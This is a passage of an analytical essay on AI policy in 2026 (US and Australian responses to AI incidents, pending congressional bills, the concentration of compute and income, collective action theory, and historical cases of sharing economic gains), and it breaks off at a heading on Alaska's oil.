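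The FTC's action supports the argument for relying on general law, which was available immediately and didn't require a definition of a frontier model. But this approach is limited, because the FTC's powers to pursue misleading claims or unreasonable carelessness towards consumers don't amount to a licensing or testing system for AI.

### Voluntary promises and a future law

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding".

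He then created a Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, and one of the leaders is to build a reporting system. But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

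The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. Almost no statute could get auditors hired within four weeks, but a company that misses the deadline breaks no law, because the accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

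Australia promised a law that went further than the recommendation behind it. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that on 10 November Albanese promised to make AI companies report breaches and to create a regulator that could evaluate models and impose significant penalties. He said the measures would go into a bill in 2027. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date.

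The government accepted all 18 recommendations two months after the email, which is quick. But the cabinet agreed to them only that morning, journalists could not read them before questioning the prime minister, and the government has kept the full report private. Voters and parliament therefore can't check whether the remedies match what went wrong. For now, the companies still decide whether to notify anyone, and OpenAI is unlikely to be penalized for the Medicare breach.

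### Haste or inaction in Congress

Congress returned from its summer recess on 14 September. The House had four legislative days before members left to campaign for the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Two days later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action before the elections "essentially shut".

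Speaker Mike Johnson thought that was the right outcome. He told CNN that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. He also argued that Congress needed more time to get the policy right and that AI companies bore responsibility (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Trump also opposed regulation, which made an agreement harder to reach (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

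His critics called this inaction. A group of House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused the administration of ignoring the problem and demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

Johnson had a point about drafting. Senators were working on a bipartisan bill to require testing and reporting of catastrophic risks, but they had not published the text, and Democrats were split over how far to go. A complete regulatory system written in four days would probably have been bad. After the 2008 crisis, Congress took 22 months to pass new rules for banks.

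His argument is much weaker against a short law on incident reporting, which needs far less design. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents. Congress also already had bills to work from in September. Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced a frontier-model bill in June, according to Crowell &amp; Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and another bipartisan House bill would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

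The critics have a stronger case against the White House than against Congress. The administration's order to cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models shows that it can act quickly, so an inability to do so does not explain why it preferred a voluntary accord for the testing incidents.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial bills in circulation by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

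- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties. It is the only one with a Republican co-sponsor.

These proposals are far more detailed than anything offered in September, which somewhat supports Johnson's request for time. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Trump, whose signature a bill would normally need, has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

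*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress on its response, but it cannot order companies to do anything.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it as early as January 2027 and the president signed it at once, these measures would start in July 2028, about two years after the Medicare breach. At the doubling times discussed earlier, the length of software task that AI models can complete would grow by a factor of 6 to 23 during those 18 months. The bill makes an exception for emergencies, allowing the Commerce Secretary to issue orders to halt a model almost immediately.

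## Does AI concentrate wealth and power without anyone planning it?

The case for urgency depends on slow lawmaking and on the assumption that income and control will end up in a few hands even if nobody plans it.

Concentration can mean several things here. A few firms could dominate the markets for chips, cloud services and models. The owners of capital could receive most of the income. Or a few companies and officials could hold political power that voters can no longer check. These outcomes have different causes, and one can happen without the others. For example, dozens of AI companies could compete fiercely and sell at cost while workers lost their wages to cheap AI.

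### Why AI markets favour large firms

A developer has to pay to train a model before earning anything from it. If training costs $1 billion, a firm with 10 million customers needs to recover $100 per customer, while a firm with 500 million needs to recover only $2. The bigger firm can charge less, still recover its costs, and put the extra revenue into its next model. This advantage is stronger for ordinary software companies, because another copy of a word processor costs almost nothing, whereas every answer from an AI model uses computing power.

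AI computing power is scarce and expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, funded by hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending a year. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held the most because of the chips it designs itself.

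Anyone else who wants to train a large model mostly has to rent compute. Epoch AI reports that even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud providers. Anthropic's comes mainly from Google and Amazon, and Google trains models that compete with Anthropic's. A supplier in that position could raise its rival's costs or give its own models priority when chips run short.

But the companies that own compute don't use all of it themselves. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Other companies can rent some of the rest if they can pay.

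### How close are the competitors?

Each of the four models that led METR's time-horizon tests at some point in 2025 came from Anthropic or OpenAI. The frequent changes of leader show strong rivalry between these two companies, but they don't show that control is spreading. Customers who switch from one to the other get a better model, but they have no say in the new terms that come with it.

Open-weight models are better evidence of an open market, because anyone can run them. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion.

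Because the lag is short, the developer that spent $1 billion on training has about four months to earn the money back before other companies can offer a similar model for little more than the cost of running it. Prices for a given level of capability have fallen steeply. Stanford's AI Index Report for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

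The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the true gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If the same correction applied to Epoch's index, four months would become nearly eight. The correction may not apply, however, and some of the measured gap may come from outside hosting companies that run open models badly. An eight-month lag is a small disadvantage for a business that wants help with invoices, but it could be a serious one for a hospital defending its network against the newest model.

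Open weights do less to spread control over infrastructure. A company that downloads GLM 5.3 for free still needs chips to run it, and will often rent them from one of the five big owners. Free models can weaken the developers while bringing more business to the cloud companies. They also depend on a few firms continuing to publish them.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

AI may also enlarge the firms that use it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could not run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether that still holds if AI can gather and process such knowledge.

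The model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a small café chain. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so it matters who owns the cafés. A manager who owns hers has something to fall back on if talks with the chain break down, which gives her a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager loses that fallback, but the chain can coordinate the two.

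The comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable an extra unit of effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value, before any coordination gain, that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get 20% of the value alone, the model guarantees that central ownership is better only when coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership may still be better below that threshold.

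The result reverses if only the manager can hold the local knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning an oven whose customers it doesn't understand, so local ownership is better. This is Hayek's argument, which AI weakens by turning local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send, such as sales records or transcripts of what the best employees tell customers. Hayek gave half-filled journeys and surplus stock as examples of what only a person on the spot would know about. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that Walmart's headquarters may now know more about them than a local shopkeeper.

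Headquarters also has limited attention. If it can handle only K of the N cafés in a chain, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same 20% autonomy, a headquarters needs a multiplier of about 4.8 if it can keep track of 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100. AI raises K, the number of cafés a headquarters can keep track of, so central ownership is worthwhile in many more cases.

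Companies were using computers to centralize decisions well before modern AI. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to direct when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Markets have also become more concentrated. The four largest US retailers' share of the market has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% now. Across the US private sector, the four largest firms in an industry have gained 5 to 8 percentage points of market share since the late 1990s. Several of the studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite link rising concentration to spending on information technology. But these are effects of databases and satellite links, and the two economists caution that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. When Anthropic let a model run a small online shop, the model failed to make a profit.

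The model can also work in the opposite direction if the knowledge at headquarters becomes easy to send to the branches, so that a café owner can get analysis that only a chain could once afford. City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* similarly argues that AI will put specialised skills within reach of ordinary workers and small businesses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect centralisation where coordination matters a great deal, which is plausible for a supermarket chain but much less so for a hairdresser. Their result concerns efficiency, so it can explain why a retailer grows, but it doesn't show that one AI developer will supply all the retailers.

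### How income moves from workers to owners

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that wages have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. The concern is that AI could also do the work people would move to next.

Once AI can do a job for less than a worker's wage, the money that paid the wage goes to whoever owns the model, the chips, the power supply and the land under the data centre. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* counts all such assets as capital, along with money. Far fewer people live mainly off assets than off wages, so income becomes more concentrated even if each employer only wanted to save on one salary.

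Workers could still become richer for a while. If the economy grew by 80% while labour's share fell from 60% to 40%, total wages would rise by a fifth. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people have more to spend but less influence over what the economy produces. In their simplified model of automation, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. One explanation is that cheap AI makes people more productive while some essential tasks still require them, but workers eventually compete for the few tasks left.

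The prediction is hard to test because rising wages fit both the optimistic view and the early part of the pessimistic one. Labour's share of income is a better indicator. A lasting fall well below 60% would support the argument, especially if the fall were largest in the industries that use AI most.

An obvious objection is that companies need customers, and customers need wages. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine accept that people now matter to the economy as both producers and consumers, but they think companies, states and wealthy owners could trade land, energy, compute and robots among themselves, leaving most people out. Nothing in economics rules this out, but it requires AI and robots to do nearly all work, including physical work, so the objection remains a good one until they can.

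More competition between AI developers would not prevent the shift from wages to capital, and could speed it up. If rivalry drives the price of AI down to the cost of running it, more employers will find it cheaper than a worker. Carvalho similarly separates economic domination by AI companies from the breakdown of democratic institutions, because only the first depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading companies. His fear that people will stop learning skills at which AI beats them, and so become less productive than they are today, does not depend on it either.

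### Why a government might stop listening

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more inclusive. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools. A government that recruits its soldiers from the population has to worry about angering people, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

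AI could remove these reasons one at a time. As AI companies produced more of the economy's output, they would pay more of the tax, and the government would depend less on taxes from ordinary workers. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons would reduce the number of police and soldiers whose obedience the government needs, and automated administration would do the same for officials. Elections might continue, but the government would face fewer consequences for ignoring voters as each reason disappeared.

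Nobody has to want this result. A minister may automate a tax office to save money, and a general may buy autonomous drones because a rival country has them. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution could make the political problem worse. If the state taxed AI companies and sent everyone a monthly payment, people would depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

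Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. In a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a natural resource, rulers can get rich without investing in the population. Equatorial Guinea and Oman had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000. In Equatorial Guinea, a small group around the president keeps the money, and 109 of every 1,000 infants died in 2010. Oman expanded its public services quickly under an autocratic sultan, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 in 1971 to 9 in 2010.

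*The Intelligence Curse* attributes such differences largely to threats of revolt, citing work by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats built welfare states when they feared for their survival. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and suppress it with drones.

Norway is a harder case for their argument. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 per inhabitant, and it was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would face AI with their institutions already in place. One of the essay's warning signs that the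 curse is taking hold is government revenue that looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo than like the rich-country average. But Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and treats its citizens well, so a high share of revenue from one source can't be enough to identify the curse.

Norway is also an imperfect comparison, because oil didn't replace its workers, who still pay taxes, staff the police and count the votes. If AI replaced workers, people would have only their votes as leverage, and no country has tested whether democracy can last under those conditions. Pensioners are perhaps the closest precedent. Most neither work nor serve in the army, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, in part because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and human officials carry out the election results.

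A smaller version of the problem could arise much earlier. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy then adopts policies that increase inequality. The loop could begin while most people still have jobs, because it only requires AI to widen existing income gaps.

### Gradual loss of influence and deliberate takeover

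*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists "human takeover" among the dangers of advanced AI, meaning that whoever controls superintelligent AI uses it to seize power. Someone has to decide to do this, and it could happen quickly. Investigators could look for the plotters, and a government could make a plot harder by dividing control over the most powerful systems. A gradual loss of influence has no plotters because it results from reasonable decisions by thousands of managers and officials, so the remedy has to change what they gain from those decisions.

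Carvalho's account of broken institutions falls somewhere between the two. He argues that once the economic and political elite no longer needs educated workers or a large army, it has an incentive to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education. That takes deliberate choices by powerful people, though not a coup. The gradual process also makes a takeover easier, because a plotter needs far fewer accomplices if a few people can run an army with machines.

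### Who keeps the gains from innovation?

History suggests that innovators keep very little of the value they create. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated that they captured about 2.2% of the total benefit from innovation in American business outside farming since the Second World War. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that their share starts at about 7% and shrinks over time. Nearly all the rest goes to customers, mainly through lower prices and better products.

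Nordhaus compared this estimate with the technology boom of the late 1990s. The rise in the value of "new economy" firms from 1995 to 2000 would have been justified if their founders could keep about 90% of the benefits they created. The historical figure is about one-fortieth of that. Investors in AI companies may be making a similar mistake, and a four-month lead over free models doesn't suggest that developers can keep most of the benefits they create.

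This is good evidence against the idea that AI developers will automatically capture most of the gains. It is much weaker evidence about the split between workers and owners, because Nordhaus's 2.2% measures the extra profit from innovation and leaves out the ordinary return on capital that the owner of a data centre or power station earns. If AI replaces workers, these returns could take a growing share of income while developers' profits stay small.

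His estimate also covers a period in which most adults earned wages and could spend them on the cheaper goods. Even a small percentage can make a company powerful. If AI created benefits worth $10 trillion a year, 2.2% would be $220 billion, shared among a handful of developers. A firm could also pass on nearly all its gains to users without giving up control over what its assistant tells them.

Another reply is that adoption will be slow. If AI takes decades to spread through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, wages will not collapse within a few years and governments will have time to adjust taxes and welfare. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also allow for a long transition in which centralisation doesn't rise steadily, because people on the spot are especially useful in turbulent times. This reply is strongest on income and political power, where the predicted changes depend on AI replacing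 large numbers of people. It is weaker on compute, because the five big owners increased their share while most businesses were still learning to use AI.

City Journal uses slow adoption to criticize redistribution. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread use of generative AI could raise world GDP by about 7% over a decade, and warns that taxes and labour rules could discourage the investment needed for this. On this view, governments should first help AI to spread and consider how to share the gains later. The order matters less if the taxes fall on profits that competition would not have removed, and waiting is risky if the owners of infrastructure become harder to tax as they grow. But the basic point is fair, because policies that hold back growth leave less to share.

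### Is it really "without coordination"?

The companies depend on government action at every stage, so the premise that income and control concentrate without public coordination is false if taken literally. Courts enforce the ownership of data centres and the $250 billion cloud contract described earlier. Without property and contract law, nobody would spend that money. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that law, policy and social norms determine which ownership arrangements are possible.

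Employment and tax law affect how quickly income moves to owners. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an employer has to follow minimum-wage and safety rules for a worker and pay social security contributions, while using AI brings few equivalent costs. An employer can therefore choose AI because the law makes the worker more expensive, even where the two would otherwise cost the same. Bell and Korinek want tax codes that don't encourage companies to automate human work.

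Public decisions also affect who has compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that has fallen over time, according to Epoch AI. US restrictions on chip exports probably contributed to this. Governments also favour some companies by subsidising their chip factories and data centres. Voters who want to restrain data centre owners can end up helping them, because a city that bans new data centres makes the existing ones scarcer and more valuable.

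Carvalho's scenario of extreme market concentration also starts with a political decision. Under pressure from foreign rivals and desperate for economic growth, policymakers create a separate legal and regulatory sphere for AI companies. The companies gain an advantage in buying other businesses and absorb much of the energy and logistics industries. Security concerns then lead governments to bring the AI companies into the national security state as partners. No one in the scenario plans for a few firms to run the world economy, but governments take several of the steps that lead to that outcome.

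A more defensible version of the premise is that concentration needs no new public coordination, because the laws that support it already exist and companies can rely on them without winning another vote. Even for this version, the evidence varies by area. Ownership of compute is concentrated and became more so through the end of 2025. The market for models is more competitive, though few firms make the best ones. The shift of income to owners and the loss of political influence are still predictions, and both depend on AI replacing far more human work than it has so far.

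The revised premise also allows more remedies. If tax law gives AI an advantage over workers, a parliament can remove that advantage without creating a new regulator or a public cloud. It would still have to overcome opposition from the companies that benefit from the present law.

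## Is it harder to share the gains widely than to let them concentrate?

A parliament that tried to remove AI's tax advantage over workers would face a few companies with a great deal to lose. Far more people would gain, but most of them only a little. The economist Mancur Olson argued in a 1965 book that the smaller group tends to win such contests, a theory he later summarised in the dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008).

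People with a common interest may not act on it, though economists before Olson often took it for granted that they would. Olson pointed out that a farmer who benefits from a tariff gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it. His dues are also far too small to decide whether the tariff passes, so if he cares only about his income, he won't pay them.

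A party therefore acts when its own share of the benefit exceeds its cost of acting. Suppose a campaign costs c and raises the chance of winning by p. A party that would receive v from a win will pay for the whole campaign only if

p × v > c.

### Five firms or 100 million households

A hypothetical rule worth $10 billion could give five firms $2 billion each or 100 million households $100 each. A $50 million lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points.

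| | Each of five firms | Each of 100 million households |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the rule passes | $2 billion | $100 |
| Expected gain from the campaign | $200 million | $10 |
| Cost of paying for the campaign alone | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of an equal share | $10 million | $0.50 |

Any one of the firms would make money by paying for the whole campaign, but no household would. If everyone paid an equal share, firms and households would get the same twentyfold return. But a household's 50 cents pays for only one hundred-millionth of the campaign, and the resulting increase in the chance of success is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a cent to that household. It gets the rest of the benefit even if it contributes nothing. So only the firms organise, although the total at stake is the same for both groups.

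Each firm is also tempted to leave the bill to the others. But because there are only five, they can meet, see who isn't paying and bargain. If one firm has much more at stake than the others, it may pay the whole bill, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small".

Large groups can organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise those who don't. Some unions made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives paid. Doctors' associations offer insurance and professional journals. The unemployed have no comparable incentives to offer and no workplace to picket. Small groups organise more easily, and established groups have more selective incentives to offer, so Olson expected collective action to favour people who were already well off,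 though not always.

Elections are the obvious objection to Olson's reasoning. Households don't have to organise if a candidate who wants their votes does it for them, and voting takes very little effort. Olson's reasoning has trouble explaining why people vote, since one vote almost never decides an election. Firms may also disagree and spend money against each other.

In the local ballot measures of 2026, voters nearly always chose tighter controls on data centres, which shows that residents can beat large companies. But people who live beside a data centre have an unusually large stake in the noise, the water and the power bills. A national rule about income from compute would matter much less to any one household, so households would depend on a politician who expected to win votes by taking their side.

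### How long does a win last?

A rule that shares the gains also has to stay in force under later governments. If it has a 95% chance of surviving each year, its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, gave similar figures in an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. He cited research which found that 4% to 5% of US federal programmes changed substantially or ended in each of their first ten years. Only about 1% a year ended outright, and about 15% had disappeared within 20 years. The 36% is therefore better read as the chance that a programme lasts 20 years without a major change than as the chance that it still exists.

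The risk also falls as a programme ages. If a programme's yearly chance of surviving intact were 95% for its first ten years and 99% after that, its chance of lasting 20 years would be 54%. One reason the risk falls is that a policy changes the politics around it, which political scientists call policy feedback.

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, describes several ways this happens. A programme gives its beneficiaries something to defend. After Congress made Civil War veterans' pensions more generous, the veterans organised to demand more. A programme can also supply the selective incentives that Olson thought large groups lacked. In Sweden, unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join. In the United States, gaps in older people's health cover allowed the AARP, an association of retired people, to sell insurance to its members, and it grew into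 a stronger lobby than pensioners had in any other country.

Social Security, the US public pension, is the best-known example. Congress created it in 1935, when older people were poor and largely unorganised. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that the pension gave them more money, more free time and a reason to follow politics. When politicians proposed cuts in the 1980s and 1990s, older people were the only age group whose letters to elected officials surged, and the letters helped defeat the proposals. In Olson's terms, the government had taken on the work of organising the group.

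This is a strong reply to the 36% figure, but it doesn't apply to every programme. Pierson wrote that nobody knew how common such effects were, because researchers had mostly studied cases chosen to illustrate them. In 2021 Congress increased the child tax credit and paid part of it in six monthly instalments to most American families with children. Child poverty fell to 5.2% on the Census Bureau's broader measure. But the payments had not created a constituency strong enough to save the increase, which Congress let lapse after a year, and the rate rose to 12.4%.

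Opponents also organise. Pierson recalls that American regulations of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which made executives more aware of their common interests and led them to form new lobbying groups. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, survived a decade of attacks but lost its requirement to buy insurance and several cost-control measures. Patashnik partly blames the law's timetable, because people saw the costs immediately while some of the main benefits took three or four years to arrive.

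He considers a policy especially vulnerable if its benefits are spread thinly and it imposes large, immediate losses on a particular group. A tax on AI companies that paid for general public spending would fit this description. A tax that paid for a visible monthly payment would have a better chance of lasting. So would a bipartisan law, since later Congresses are less likely to repeal laws that both parties supported.

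Concentration also ends eventually, so a fair comparison must include how long it lasts. If broad sharing has a 5% chance of ending each year, it lasts 20 years on average. If concentrated periods last 50 years, a country that alternates between the two will have broad sharing for 20 years in every 70, or 29% of the time. If loyal beneficiaries cut the yearly risk to 1%, sharing will last 100 years on average, and the share of time rises to 67%. Good programme design can therefore remove the disadvantage that Olson identified, provided concentration still ends.

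### Five cases from history

The durations in the table are rough because the dates depend on what counts as concentration. For the railways it means that companies could set their own rates, for electricity and phones that most people went without, for Britain that wages lagged behind output, and for Alaska that residents received no direct income from the oil.

| Case | How long it lasted | What ended it | Votes or workers' bargaining power? |
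|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | About 35 years, from the early 1870s to 1906 | Federal power over maximum rates | Mostly votes |
| US rural electricity | 54 years, 1882 to 1936 | Public loans to cooperatives | Votes |
| British industrialisation | About 60 years, 1780 to 1840 | Investment, with political reform later | Neither at first, probably both later |
| Alaskan oil | 14 years, 1968 to 1982 | A public fund and an equal dividend | Votes |
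| Mobile phones | About 25 years, 1983 to 2008 | Cheaper phones and competition | Neither directly |

#### Railways

American railways grew with land grants and public subsidies, and they were almost unregulated until the 1870s, according to *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. A farmer with only one line near his land had to pay what it charged, while large shippers negotiated secret discounts. Farmers organised through the Grange, which also offered social events and cooperative buying, and several Midwestern states capped rates. The Grange had more than 800,000 members in 1875 but lost most of them within five years.

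In 1886 the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating rail journeys that crossed their borders. Congress had debated a federal law for over a decade, and now passed one with support from both major parties and pressure groups in every region (University of Groningen, *The Interstate Commerce Act*). The president approved it on 4 February 1887. The Act made the railways the first industry under federal regulation (National Archives, *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*). It required "reasonable and just" rates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce them.

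Railway owners then used the courts, appointments to the commission and political pressure to weaken the law, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *interstate commerce act of 1887*. Their biggest success came in May 1897, when the Supreme Court held in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* that the commission could not set rates because Congress had not expressly given it that power. Congress granted that power in the Hepburn Act of June 1906, 19 years after the original law. Even then, the commission could set a maximum rate only after holding a hearing and rejecting the existing rate, and the Act did not define a reasonable rate, which left the courts to apply their own standard (Gordon, *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*).

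Votes did the most to make the railways share their gains, with help from merchants, who were fewer than farmers but had more at stake. Workers' bargaining power contributed little, and federal troops had helped to break a national railway strike in 1894. But the railways also passed on much of their gains before anyone could force them to. The average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile fell by more than half between 1870 and 1900, partly because prices in general were falling. Competition and better technology also lowered the average, but they didn't protect towns with only one line from high charges.

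#### Rural electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. By the mid-1930s about nine in ten urban homes in the United States had electricity, compared with roughly one farm in ten. Private companies thought long lines to scattered farms would be unprofitable. The farmers had the problem Adam Smith described in 1776, that country people, "dispersed in distant places, cannot easily combine together".

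President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935, and the Rural Electrification Act of May 1936 made it permanent by law. The agency gave low-interest loans to cooperatives that farmers formed to build and own their power lines. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and nearly four-fifths by 1950. Private companies had been connecting a growing number of farms before the Depression and would presumably have reached many of the others eventually, so the Act's main effect was to bring electricity to farms a generation sooner.

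The programme also shows policy feedback. The government had helped to create organised groups of rural customers, much as Swedish policy had strengthened the unions. The cooperatives formed a national association in 1942, and in 1944 Congress cut the interest on their loans to 2% and gave them up to 35 years to repay. Hundreds of the cooperatives still operate.

Votes were decisive, because the programme followed Roosevelt's victory in 1932 and needed Congress to fund it. The programme redistributed less than it might seem to, because the cooperatives had to repay the loans.

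#### Engels' pause

British industrialisation is the hardest case for the view that sharing the gains always requires politics. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, when the pause was ending. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

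Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and returned to its old level by about 1900. Capital's share more than doubled, from 20% to over 40%, and stayed near that level until the First World War. Landowners' share shrank.

In Allen's model, investment explains both the pause in wage growth and its end. New machines let each worker produce more, but only with more factories, housing and equipment. Capital was therefore scarce, so its owners earned high profits while wages stagnated. The owners saved and invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology. After that, higher productivity raised wages too.

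Population growth made the shortage worse, because the additional workers also needed equipment. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared. He concludes that the rise in inequality ended itself.

Other economic historians dispute the facts. Gregory Clark believes wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures suggest, which would make workers the main winners. Allen replies that even Clark's wage series contains a pause. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts argues that wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what firms sold, and that labour's share of income changed little. Workers gained less because the things they bought, especially food, fell in price more slowly than factory goods. If he is right, the period is a weak example of technology moving income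 from workers to owners.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson emphasise politics much more in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that new technology raises wages only if it makes workers more useful, for example by creating new tasks, and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. In Britain, railways and later industries created many new jobs, while unions and political reform gave workers more power.

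Acemoglu and James Robinson explain in a 2000 article why the rich agreed to share power. An elite facing unrest can promise to spend more on the poor, but it can break that promise once the unrest ends. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because the poor will still have the vote then. Their account addresses the same problem as the 36% calculation, since a payment is much easier to reverse than a change in who governs.

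Allen is probably right that investment ended the pause in wage growth. Wages began to rise in the 1840s, too late for most people who had started work in 1780 but well before workers made their main political gains. Parliament gave large numbers of urban working men the vote only in 1867 and extended it to many rural workers in 1884, and unions did not gain a secure legal position until the 1870s. Unions and votes probably helped workers to gain more afterwards. From 1860 to 1900 wages grew by 1.61% a year, faster than output per worker at 1.03%, and Allen's model reproduces the division of income less well for those years than for the earlier ones.

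#### Alaska's oil

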